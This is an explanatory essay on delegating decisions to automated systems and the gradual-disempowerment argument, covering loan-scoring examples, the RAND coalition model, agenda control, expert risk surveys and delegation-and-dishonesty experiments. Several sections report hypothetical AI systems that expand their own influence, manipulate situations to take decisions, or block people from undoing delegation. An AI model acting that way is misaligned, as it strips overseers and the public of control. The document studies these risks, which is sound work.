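# Why societies hand decisions to automated systems, and whether they can take them back

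## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Delegation to automated systems means letting software make a decision that a person used to make, or letting it settle the decision in practice while a person still signs off. Governments have delegated benefit payments, stock exchanges have delegated share trades, and hospitals, courts and technology companies have moved parts of their own work to software. Most of these decisions are routine, meaning that an institution makes them many times under the same rules, and each handover usually has a sensible reason behind it. The worry is that after enough handovers, people might keep their posts and titles but no longer be able to change much. Whether that happens depends on details that the word "automation" leaves out, most of which can be illustrated with a loan application.

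### One loan application, three degrees of delegation

A woman asks her bank for a loan. Before the bank had software for this, a loan officer read her file, perhaps met her, and said yes or no. The bank can now give software one of three degrees of control over that decision.

A bank delegates the least when its software only advises. The software reads a loan applicant's income, debts and repayment history and displays a recommendation, and a loan officer decides. To go faster, the bank can let the software's answer take effect at a set time, such as five o'clock, unless an officer objects. The bank can also let the software decide alone. The applicant then gets her answer in seconds, and nobody at the bank opens the file unless she complains.

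Automated systems differ in what happens when nobody acts. If software only advises a bank's loan officer, no money goes out until she acts. If it decides unless she objects, her silence counts as consent. With two hours to review 300 decisions a day, she would have 24 seconds for each, and so little chance to use her right to object. If the software decides alone, the bank can correct mistakes only after they have affected the applicant.

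At each degree the officer loses discretion, the freedom an official or professional has to judge a single case. She may know that the applicant earned little last year because of parental leave, and the software may have no field for that. The institution does not necessarily lose control when the officer does, because somebody there still chooses which data the software reads and where the line between yes and no falls. A credit committee that makes these choices, checks the results and can switch the software off may have more control over lending than it had when forty officers each followed their own habits.

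### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal or official right to make, change or cancel a decision. Effective control is the practical ability to do so, which requires time, information, skill and a real alternative. A person or institution can quite easily have one kind of control without the other.

Suppose the bank has money for 20 loans and receives 200 applications. Software ranks them and shows the officer the top 25. She reads all 25 carefully, rejects five and approves the rest. She made every approval herself, but the software eliminated 175 applicants without her knowing who they were. If the bank shows her the full list, she won't have time to review it properly. Even with enough time, she may lack the skill to judge an application without the ranking, particularly if she joined after the software arrived. This is called deskilling, the loss of an ability because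 a system now does the work that kept it in practice. She also needs a practical way to overrule the software. If she must write a page of justification each time she departs from the ranking but nothing when she agrees, the bank is more or less telling her to follow it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, also makes her less likely to disagree.

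So the rules can require human oversight (a person's duty and power to check, change or stop what a system decides) even when none happens in practice. Counting how often the officer overrules the software doesn't show whether she is overseeing it either. If she agrees with it 99 times in 100, she may be approving whatever appears on the screen, or the software may be right 99 times in 100. A better test is whether she notices when the software is wrong, and whether the applicant then gets a different answer.

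### Rules, scores and agents

"Software" has so far covered three rather different things.

The simplest automated system is a fixed rule written as code, such as "refuse if repayments on all debts exceed 40% of monthly income". Anyone who can read the rule can spot a mistake in it and predict the decision in a given case. But a mistake in the rule affects every case it covers, all at once.

A statistical score works from past cases. The bank feeds a model thousands of old loans whose endings it knows, and the model learns how strongly each fact about a borrower went together with default. For a new applicant it returns a probability of default, *p*. That number is not yet a decision. If the bank earns *g* on a loan that the borrower repays and loses *l* on one that she does not, lending pays on average when

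(1 − *p*)*g* > *pl*, which is the same as *p* < *g*/(*g* + *l*).

With a gain of 1,000 and a loss of 9,000, the cutoff is a 10% chance of default. If the bank finds a way to recover more from defaulters and the loss falls to 4,000, the cutoff rises to 20%, and applicants between 10% and 20% now get loans although nothing about them has changed. Whoever sets the cutoff decides all of their cases at once, while the officer at the desk sees only a number. The score also depends on the bank's old files. If earlier officers refused nearly everyone from one district, the bank has few records of people from that district repaying loans.

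An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal without approval for each step. An agent told to process the application might ask the woman for payslips, write to her employer, propose a smaller loan and send her a contract. An officer who sees only the contract would have to retrace every step to find out whether one went wrong. Several of those steps are small decisions that nobody at the bank had listed as decisions.

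All three kinds are in use. Benefit offices in the Netherlands and Sweden have relied on coded rules, judges in Kentucky receive a risk score, and AI companies now give research tasks to agents. Applying a finding about one kind to another requires some argument, because a clerk can check a rule in ways that she cannot check hours of an agent's work.

### Why people delegate and why they refuse

The obvious reasons to automate a decision are cost and speed. Software can process thousands of files in a day, far more than an officer can, and applicants want quick answers too. According to an entry in PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of AI threats, people hand over control even to systems that have already caused harm, often because the systems do the job as well as a person or cost less. This is an assertion rather than a measurement, but people commonly buy things for these reasons.

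One convenience of handing over a decision is relief from having to choose. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI chatbots respond when a simulated user asks them to make an important life decision. In early trials the chatbots consistently left the choice to the user, so the researchers added reasons for the chatbot to decide, such as the user's stress. The test measures chatbots rather than people, but stress is a recognisable reason for wanting someone else to decide.

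Following the software's advice protects a loan officer from blame. If she lends against the advice and the borrower defaults, she has to justify her decision, but if she followed it, she can blame the software. Competition also pushes banks to automate, because a bank that takes a week to decide will lose customers to one that takes a minute, whatever its managers think of personal interviews. This competitive pressure is central to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture.

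Fairness, accountability and the wish to decide for oneself are reasons not to hand a decision to a machine. A refused applicant may want someone to look at her own circumstances. She may also want the decision made by a person who has to give her reasons and can be held responsible for bad ones. Some people would rather make a worse choice themselves than have a better one made for them.

But these values can favor either human or automated decisions, so knowing that someone values fairness does not tell you which she will prefer. She may want identical applicants to get identical answers, which forty officers with different temperaments will not give. Someone whom officials have treated badly may prefer software that cannot hear her accent, though it may have picked up the same prejudice from old files.

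### An old worry and its present definition

The fear that machines will end up in charge is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals, and that people fed them, repaired them and helped them multiply. He expected that in time humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Sturgeon and colleagues call the letter perhaps the first documented warning of existential risk from AI. It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant it, but his remedy is also a test of whether a handover can be undone. He proposed destroying every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

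Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* in 1960, argued that people may be able to understand a machine in principle and still understand it too late, like a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall. Their criticism then has no effect, even though they are still free to make it. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a program that learned to play draughts, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmers' intentions. That may well be true, but it does not answer Wiener, whose argument assumes only that the machine acts faster than its owner can check.

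The current standard wording comes from the AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 1,700 risks that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collected from 74 earlier frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists "loss of human agency and autonomy" as one of 24 types of risk. The definition covers both people "delegating key decisions to AI systems" and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. The possible results it lists are that people feel disempowered, can no longer shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled". A social media feed fits the second part of the definition, since it can shape how people spend an evening without their having chosen to hand it that decision.

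The wording counts delegation as part of the risk even where it serves people well. It also mixes feeling in control with having control, and the loan officer with her 25 files may feel entirely in charge whether or not she is. It is safer to define human agency as people's capacity to set goals and shape outcomes, alone or together. Sturgeon and colleagues use a similar definition but confine it to individuals, which leaves out what a town or an electorate can do collectively.

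### How 272 experts rated the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate all 24 types of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists professors, policymakers, staff of government AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies among the panel. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. The group that rated the severity of loss of human agency, 127 experts, was one of the larger ones.

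For each risk, each expert looked ahead to 2030 and divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming no new measures against AI risks and once assuming cost-effective ones.

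Of the 24 risks, the panel rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization and false information as the five most severe, ahead of loss of human agency. Their average severities were between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. The panel also estimated that, if cost-effective measures were taken, every risk would still have at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five would have more than a 10% chance. Loss of human agency was not one of those five, so the panel's estimate for it was between 5% and 10%.

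That is a high probability for a catastrophe within five years, and there are reasons to think it is too high. The panel was pessimistic in general, giving 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance if no new measures were taken. Its members were specialists in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than proven forecasters do. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the team could track, 163 completed the survey, and worried people may have been more willing to take part. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

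Other features of the study probably lowered the experts' rating of this risk. The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, from deaths to privacy, but not the loss of the ability to decide. The closest categories are civil rights and democratic norms. A country could hand most of its routine decisions to software without deaths or financial losses and score very low on this scale. Saeri and colleagues concede that experts may find it easier to picture a security catastrophe than one that arrives through gradual social change. Their results for overreliance on AI, the most similar risk in the MIT list, suggest the same. It ranked twentieth for severity but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that worried them most. The 5% to 10% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much control people will lose.

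### Four questions for any handover

Four questions are more useful for finding out what happened in a particular office, which a survey cannot show. The bank example again illustrates them.

*Who gained from delegating?* The bank may spend less on salaries, the applicant may get an answer a week sooner, and the officer may no longer have to make a decision she disliked. Often the person who chose to delegate is not the one who benefits.

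Effective control may have stayed with the officer, moved up to the credit committee, or left the bank. One of the Delphi experts observed that many developers switch on a cloud company's bias checker and trust it to work as advertised. When that happens, neither the officer nor the committee knows much about what the checker catches.

Another expert on the panel wrote that a bank is highly exposed to a biased system, but that a person denied a loan is even more exposed, although she isn't the system's user. The panel as a whole rated users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and gave AI developers and governments the main responsibility for prevention.

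Reversibility is whether an institution could return a delegated decision to people, and how difficult and expensive that would be. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, from the American policy institute RAND, advises organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. For high-stakes fields such as democratic government and the military, it also suggests a minimum human presence in every decisive coalition, meaning any group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. On a bank's five-member credit committee that decides by majority, any three members form such a coalition. If three of them always vote as the model recommends, the other two cannot change the result. The bank could test whether its staff can still make lending decisions by switching the software off for a week, but it would need officers who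 can still assess a loan file and customers willing to wait.

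## The argument that competition makes people give up control

A bank that switches off its lending software for a week will lose some applicants to banks that keep theirs running. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about whole societies. They think people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power, because at each step they gain more by handing over a little more control than by keeping it. They also think the loss could be permanent and could plausibly end in human extinction or something close to it.

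This is a large conclusion to draw from faster loan decisions. It depends on several premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

### Why institutions have needed people

Institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that institutions have also needed people. A company cannot run without workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, and it needs clerks, soldiers and police officers, any of whom may refuse an order. Culture has needed people too, because a song or a belief spreads only if somebody repeats it. This need gives people influence beyond their legal rights. For example, rulers who cared little for their subjects have still paid for schools because they wanted clerks who could read.

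AI could make companies and governments less dependent on people. If software and robots did most of the work, companies could produce without employees, and a government could live on taxes from whoever owned the machines. With automated surveillance and weapons, it would also depend less on soldiers' obedience. Citizens could keep every formal right they have now, including the vote, but they would have less power to enforce those rights. A government that ignores an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny. Those risks would be much smaller if few people worked, paid taxes or served in the military.

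Competition explains why people would hand decisions to automated systems even if they saw where it led. A company that keeps a person involved in every decision loses customers, as a slow bank does, and then investors. Share traders have already competed on speed in this way. Armies may face the strongest pressure, because a commander who waits for human approval could lose to one who does not.

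Kulveit and colleagues also argue that when people lose control in one domain, they lose control in the others. Companies that earn more from AI have more money to lobby for rules that favor AI. People who spend their days talking to AI companions may find it natural to let AI into government, and a government that relies on AI advisers may write laws that let companies automate further. If only the economy changed, voters could still tax the owners of the machines and share out the money. The argument therefore fails for any society in which people keep control of one domain and can use it to correct the other two.

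The last step in the argument is from lost influence to harm. People need land, energy and food, but somebody may be able to make more money by using these for something else. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people without influence would then be unable to defend their share.

### Earlier versions

Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher, had made much of this case before. In a 2014 passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, he wrote that people would find it harder and harder to control events directly once machines did nearly all productive work, including management and investment. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described a catastrophe in which machine learning makes society much better at reaching whatever goals it can measure. For example, police can measure reported crimes, and software built to lower that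 number may do so by discouraging people from reporting them. This catastrophe would be slower than the usual picture of a malicious AI system that takes its makers by surprise, which he rejected. He also described a more sudden possibility, in which training produces systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually break down together.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, bases the argument on natural selection, which requires only that individuals vary, that new ones resemble the ones they come from, and that some leave more copies than others. AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many versions, build new ones out of those that sold well and abandon the rest. If companies that give their AI more freedom do better, the AI systems that spread will be the ones suited to more freedom. The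 comparison is weakened by the fact that customers and developers do the selecting. This makes the process more like dog breeding than life in the wild, and breeders can refuse to breed from a dog that bites. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on buyers who either fail to notice the bad traits or would lose too much by turning them down.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, reduces the argument to five steps. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions. People therefore give them most decisions in which competence matters. The systems can often take other decisions too, by manipulating the situation. Once they make most decisions, humans lose control of the future. A future without human control turns out badly by human standards. The group's researchers, Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, note that AI need not think better than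 people for the argument to hold, because it could be cheaper or faster instead.

They also give the main counterargument, which is that people do not generally lose power by owning software that is far more capable than they are, even when it makes many decisions for them. A driver whose satellite navigation system chooses every turn still chooses the destination. The number of decisions AI makes is therefore a poor measure of human control, and the claim that humans lose control when AI makes most decisions needs a further reason. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition is that reason. On their account, a driver can lose control of the destination too if everyone who insists on choosing it goes out of business.

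### A firm and its rival

Suppose a firm can hand its customers' complaints to software. This would save the firm 10 in wages but cost it 4 to correct the software's errors. It would also cost people outside the firm 9, for example because the software wrongly reports some customers to a credit agency. The firm delegates because it gains 10 − 4 = 6, but society as a whole loses 9 − 6 = 3.

Economists call the 9 an external cost, and their usual remedy is to make the firm pay it. Delegating would then bring the firm 6 − 9 = −3, so it would keep its staff. So far, the example presents the same problem as a factory that pollutes a river, which existing theory covers and governments have dealt with many times.

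Now add a rival. Suppose that a firm which delegates alone answers complaints faster and takes business worth 8 from the other. If both delegate, no business moves. With the charge of 9 in force, these are the firm's results:

| | Rival keeps its staff | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its staff | 0 | −8 |
| Firm delegates | 5 | −3 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm does better by delegating, and the same is true for the rival. So both delegate and each loses 3, although both would have broken even if neither had delegated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A charge equal to the harm no longer stops the firms from delegating, and the government would have to raise it above 14 to do so.

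It could do that or ban the practice, but it would have to know roughly what the firms stand to gain and enforce the rule on firms that might move abroad. The example also shows that competition has to be fairly strong to outweigh an ordinary charge, since both firms would keep their staff if the business at stake were worth less than 3.

People can undermine something they all need even when they aren't competing. In a model summarised by MIT, people who get good information from AI agents have less reason to learn things for themselves. Their learning would have added to the general knowledge that everyone draws on, so that shared knowledge shrinks. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI does more harm than good, and a community has to keep its general knowledge above a certain threshold. As with the firm, the person who delegates gets the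 benefit, while other people bear part of the harm.

In an online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, a defender of the argument offered a starker model of competition. Two teams, A and B, each consist of people and AI. The people start in charge and decide every week whether to stay in charge. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same, provided its people are certain to stay in charge. The defender predicted that team A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in charge.

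The logic is hard to fault, because adding a condition can never raise the best result available. Team B can at most match the other team, and it falls behind whenever the most powerful plan removes the people. But the model also assumes that the weaker team disappears, however small the difference. A sceptic in the same discussion asked why both teams couldn't survive, and whether B's disadvantage would recur every week or happen once. If keeping people in charge reduced team B's relative power by 1% once, B would stay at 99% for good, whereas a 1% reduction every week would leave it at about 59% after a year and still falling.

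### Counting who can carry a vote

These examples treat a firm or a team as a single decision-maker. In most institutions, several people decide together, and AI may take over only some of their votes. To account for this, Alvin Moon, a mathematician, and Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, based the model behind RAND's advice on reversibility on social choice theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes this field as the study of how a group such as an electorate, a court or a committee can reach a coherent decision from its members' individual judgments.

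The model starts from decisive coalitions, such as any three of the five members of the bank's credit committee. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive once any member left. RAND proposes three measures: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

The credit committee, for example, has ten minimal coalitions, because there are ten ways to choose three of its five members. When all five members are human, all ten coalitions are entirely human. The table shows how the number of all-human coalitions changes as AI systems take over seats one at a time.

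| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first replacement removes a fifth of the human seats but six of the ten all-human coalitions. With two AI members, the three remaining people can pass something without an AI vote only if they all agree. With three, the AI members can pass anything on their own, and people need at least one AI vote to pass anything. Somebody who watched only the number of seats would miss these differences, because each of the five replacements changes that number by one.

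Moon and Boudreaux call the replacement of people by AI voters "AI enfranchisement". They call it "human disenfranchisement" when people lose influence because software takes over their part of a decision and nobody gets their seat. If two of the five members leave and the bank abolishes their seats, all the coalitions are still human, but any two of the remaining three members can carry a vote that used to take three.

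In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A five-member committee with three AI members has ten minimal coalitions if each member votes independently. But if the three AI members are copies of one system and always vote alike, they act as one member with three votes. No other group can win without them, so the committee has reached the end state. With two identical copies and three people, there would be four minimal coalitions: the three people together, or the two copies with any one person. Counting seats therefore understates the effect of AI if institutions all buy from the same supplier.

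A human dictator meets the formal condition for the end state as well as an AI system does. The number of coalitions measures only how concentrated power has become. To tell whether people still hold that power, we have to know who belongs to the coalitions.

### Choosing what the committee sees

A committee with five human members and ten human coalitions can still decide very little if software chose the options. RAND calls this agenda control, and counting votes does not detect it. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three ways to lose control, because people never learn which options the AI left out. The loan officer who received 25 of 200 files was in that position.

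Software can have this effect without leaving anything out. In another invented example, the five committee members have money for a housing estate, a factory or a port. Two members rank the projects housing, factory, port. Another two rank them factory, port, housing, and the fifth ranks them port, housing, factory. Housing beats the factory by three votes to two, the factory beats the port by four to one, and the port beats housing by three to two. The French mathematician Condorcet described majority preferences that form a circle like this in the eighteenth century.

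If the committee compares two projects and then sets the winner against the third, the project left out of the first vote wins. Housing wins if the committee starts with the factory and the port, the port wins if it starts with housing and the factory, and the factory wins if it starts with the port and housing. Whoever writes the agenda therefore chooses the winner, even though the members see every option and vote honestly each time.

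Economists knew of this problem in companies long before AI. In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued that real authority, their term for effective control, goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice to managers, cites their argument. An AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign every decision. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares this to Ming China, where officials drafted replies for the emperor to approve. He could refuse any draft, but approving it was easier, as it is for a modern official who fears blame for overruling software.

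Agenda control has remedies. *Behavioural feasible set* also cites work by Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole, who found that advocates give selective information, but that competition between them limits the damage when the losing side can appeal. A bank could ask a second system to argue for the applicants its first system left out, though two systems trained on the same old files may well overlook the same people. More simply, Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he asks a chatbot anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

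### Taking control back

Institutions correct bad decisions all the time, so the claim that this loss of control would be permanent needs its own argument. Boudreaux gives several reasons in the RAND interview. If AI systems were in control, they would have to agree to give it up, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from thousands of connected decisions would be complicated and expensive. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models the loss of skills, with a threshold between two lasting outcomes.

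Christiano described the end of this process on AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI. He imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other way of getting the work done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to undo the arrangement. He said that, counting the AI workers, almost everybody doing anything in the world would oppose undoing it.

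These reasons describe a world that has already delegated nearly everything, and they explain little about how it would get there. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the process into four stages: people transfer important authority to AI, they lose meaningful influence, they lose any realistic way of restoring it, and the loss becomes permanent. Each stage needs its own evidence, because people who have delegated may still keep the right to decide, an alternative supplier, or an institution that can revise the arrangement. This is a fair demand, and Kulveit and colleagues do not fully meet it, because they describe how each stage could lead to the next but do not establish how often it does.

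### Whether people would put up with it

Workers who lose their income and voters who lose their influence usually object. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for leaving this out. His criticism is partly about their method, because every feedback in their scenario reinforces the loss of control, and people only watch as society moves towards catastrophe.

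Jedlička gives examples of people who resisted automation. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He notes that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. He also expects countries to take different approaches, because the European Union regulates more than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party keeps a tight hold on China's economy. A permanent, global loss of control would happen only if all of them failed to prevent it.

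His examples show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance works. Jedlička himself says that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and factories kept installing machines. The screenwriters won limits on how studios may use AI, but they did so by withholding work that the studios still needed, a power that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. Resistance may therefore work only if it comes early. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt but expect a security apparatus equipped with AI to contain it.

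Differences between countries help only if a country can stay cautious without losing too much. A country that keeps people in charge of its hospitals loses little when its neighbour automates. Keeping people in charge is riskier in export industries and in war, where the neighbour's choice affects the country directly.

Jedlička also discusses lock-in, the way early choices become hard to reverse. His example is the Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over the width of British railway tracks. It shows, as he intends, that a political decision can redirect a technology. But it also shows how long such a decision can bind later generations, which supports the claim of irreversibility. He concedes that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them. His objection gives reason to think that a smooth,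 unopposed loss of control is less likely, but it doesn't establish who would win a conflict over control.

### How fast institutions change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that people would give up control quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society profoundly. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, which is slow. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work, which took around forty years. Rapid progress in AI since the paper was published does not by itself refute their argument, which is about how quickly organisations can change.

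Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to remain in control. They think more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI, just as many workers moved to operating and supervising machines when these took over manual labour. Companies have a reason to pay for this supervision, since AI that nobody controls makes expensive mistakes.

In the invented example, that reason covers the 4 that the firm pays for its own errors, but not the 9 that falls on outsiders, unless a court or a regulator steps in. A supervisor also keeps her job only as long as firms with supervisors can compete with firms without them. They can if supervisors catch enough costly mistakes, and competition will then protect human control. But if the software becomes so reliable that she catches only one mistake a year, her employer will probably question whether to keep paying her. So Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about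 the coming decades, and Kulveit and colleagues about what comes later. Slow adoption would still matter a great deal, because it would give legislatures time to act while they can. For the same reason, some people in the AI industry now call for slower development.

### What control there is to lose

Nobody controls the world now. Even if most citizens of a democracy wanted a particular company to switch off a data centre, they couldn't simply force it to, because property law and the courts protect the company. Some companies ignore laws, and wealth and political influence are already concentrated among a small number of people. Critics can reasonably ask what control "humanity" has to lose, and how anyone would notice losing it.

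A large majority that cared enough could still elect legislators who would change the law on data centres. It might take years, and a determined minority might delay it, but societies have used this power to end child labour and ban leaded petrol. Collective control could therefore be defined as the ability of a large and lasting majority to get its way within, say, ten years. Many countries would fail even this modest standard today. In those countries, other people usually hold the power, and they age, quarrel and need help from others. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about power that no human would hold.

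Even so, the objection has merit, because most people might lose control long before everyone does. A factory worker who loses her job and bargaining power gains little if a few hundred owners of AI companies are still in charge. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen as a transfer of power from many people to few, which would be serious even if those few never lost control.

### If AI did what its owners wanted

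Researchers call an AI system aligned when it reliably does what the people responsible for it intend. The sceptic in the online discussion thought that alignment would largely solve the problem. People with power want to keep it, so if they had capable and honest AI, they would ask it how to do that and refuse any arrangement that removed them. They would do this out of selfishness, without needing to cooperate with anyone. Team B's aligned AI could pursue power by the same means as team A's and still leave the final say to people. Keeping everybody alive would also be cheap, because feeding humanity costs around 1% of world output.

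The sceptic also worked out what happens if alignment is not yet solved. Suppose two AI companies race, and B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three to plus three months. B spends one month on safety, so it wins only if its lead was more than a month, which has a one in three chance. If the month's work has a 50% chance of success, B has a one in six chance of both winning and keeping control. With perfectly aligned AI and no delay, the chance would have been one in two. These are bad odds, but they describe a failure to align AI during a race, which the sceptic considers a different danger from gradual disempowerment.

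The defender replied that competition would keep making people choose between safety and winning. An aligned AI could truthfully tell its owners that it can build a successor that will beat the competition and has a 90% chance of being aligned. Owners facing defeat might accept. If this repeats with each generation, the chance that all the successors are aligned falls below half at the seventh. The two sides disagree mainly about whether safety requires a sacrifice only once, as the sceptic expects, or in every round, as the defender expects.

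An AI system can also reduce people's control while doing what they ask. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) simulated a person who repeatedly chooses among several actions while an AI system suggests the most valuable one and slightly influences that action's value. The simulated person lost agency over time. In another version, the AI had to avoid suggestions that it estimated would reduce the person's future options too far, and the options remained. The result depends on the influence that the researchers built in, so it shows only that such a loss is possible.

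*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, connects such cases to the argument about competition. It argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams let the AI distort their judgment or values, and the teams win anyway because they are faster, more and more important work will reflect values that its human authors do not really hold. The study adds that relying on an AI system's judgment is a loss only if the person ends up with a false picture of the world or with judgments that are not her own.

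If alignment works, it is hard to see why everyone with power would lose it, and on this point the sceptic has the stronger argument. But as the sceptic acknowledged, this is little comfort to the rest of humanity.

### What evidence could settle it

Oil provides a rough test of the idea that governments serve people because they need them. A state funded by oil needs less from its taxpayers, as would a state funded by AI. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over a much longer period and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The idea is plausible, but a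 government's need for its people is at most one of several influences on whether it serves them.

Statisticians can check whether AI is removing the need for workers, because they already publish the share of national income that goes to wages and the share of tax revenue that comes from taxing wages. If it is, both shares should fall over time. A fall would not prove that AI was the cause, but the argument would be much weaker if neither fell as AI spread through the economy.

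Researchers can also measure how much business a firm loses to competitors when human review slows it down. The result in the invented example depended on this figure, and real firms know roughly what it is. A bank could add human review at half of its branches, chosen at random, and count the applicants who go elsewhere and the bad loans it avoids. The results will probably differ between industries, because a few seconds matter to a share trader but hardly at all to someone buying a house.

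In the RAND interview, Boudreaux proposes tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system covers. He is more interested in how these measures change over time than in any single value. But a fall in overrides would be as ambiguous as the loan officer's rare disagreements with her software. Moon and Boudreaux are also developing "agency audits" that a government or company could use to assess how a new AI model affects human decision-making. AI developers already test new models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and biological weapons. RAND recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, add the composition of coalitions to the risks it measures.

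Nobody can yet test whether losses of human control in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another as strongly as the argument requires. AI has not replaced people on the scale the argument describes in any of the three, and many other things affect all of them at once, which makes its effects hard to isolate. It is even harder to test whether the losses would be permanent, because no number of years without a recovery can prove that one will never come. Researchers can study permanence only on a small scale, in institutions that handed a decision to software and later tried to take it back.

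## Experiments on who delegates, and why

The argument from competition assumes that people delegate because it gives them an advantage. Researchers have found experimental evidence that people also delegate for other reasons, such as avoiding guilt, and that they would give up money to go on deciding for themselves.

### Ten rolls of a die

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. It mostly used the die-roll task, a standard test of honesty. Participants watched a die roll on a screen and reported the number, earning one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The possible gain of 25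 cents is small, but earlier research found that behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. The researchers varied how people instructed the program.

| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number herself | 95% |
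| Program with explicit rules | Wrote what to report for each of the six faces | about 75% |
| Program trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | about 50% |
| Program with a general goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, about 600 could choose whether to use the program, and the rest had to report the rolls themselves. About half of those with a choice used the program, regardless of how they had to instruct it. Their honesty rates were almost the same as in the table.

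Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest or look dishonest to others, which is part of why they turn down profitable lies. Cheating by explicit rule means writing something like "if the die shows one, report six", but someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to state the lie and can tell herself that she only asked for a good result.

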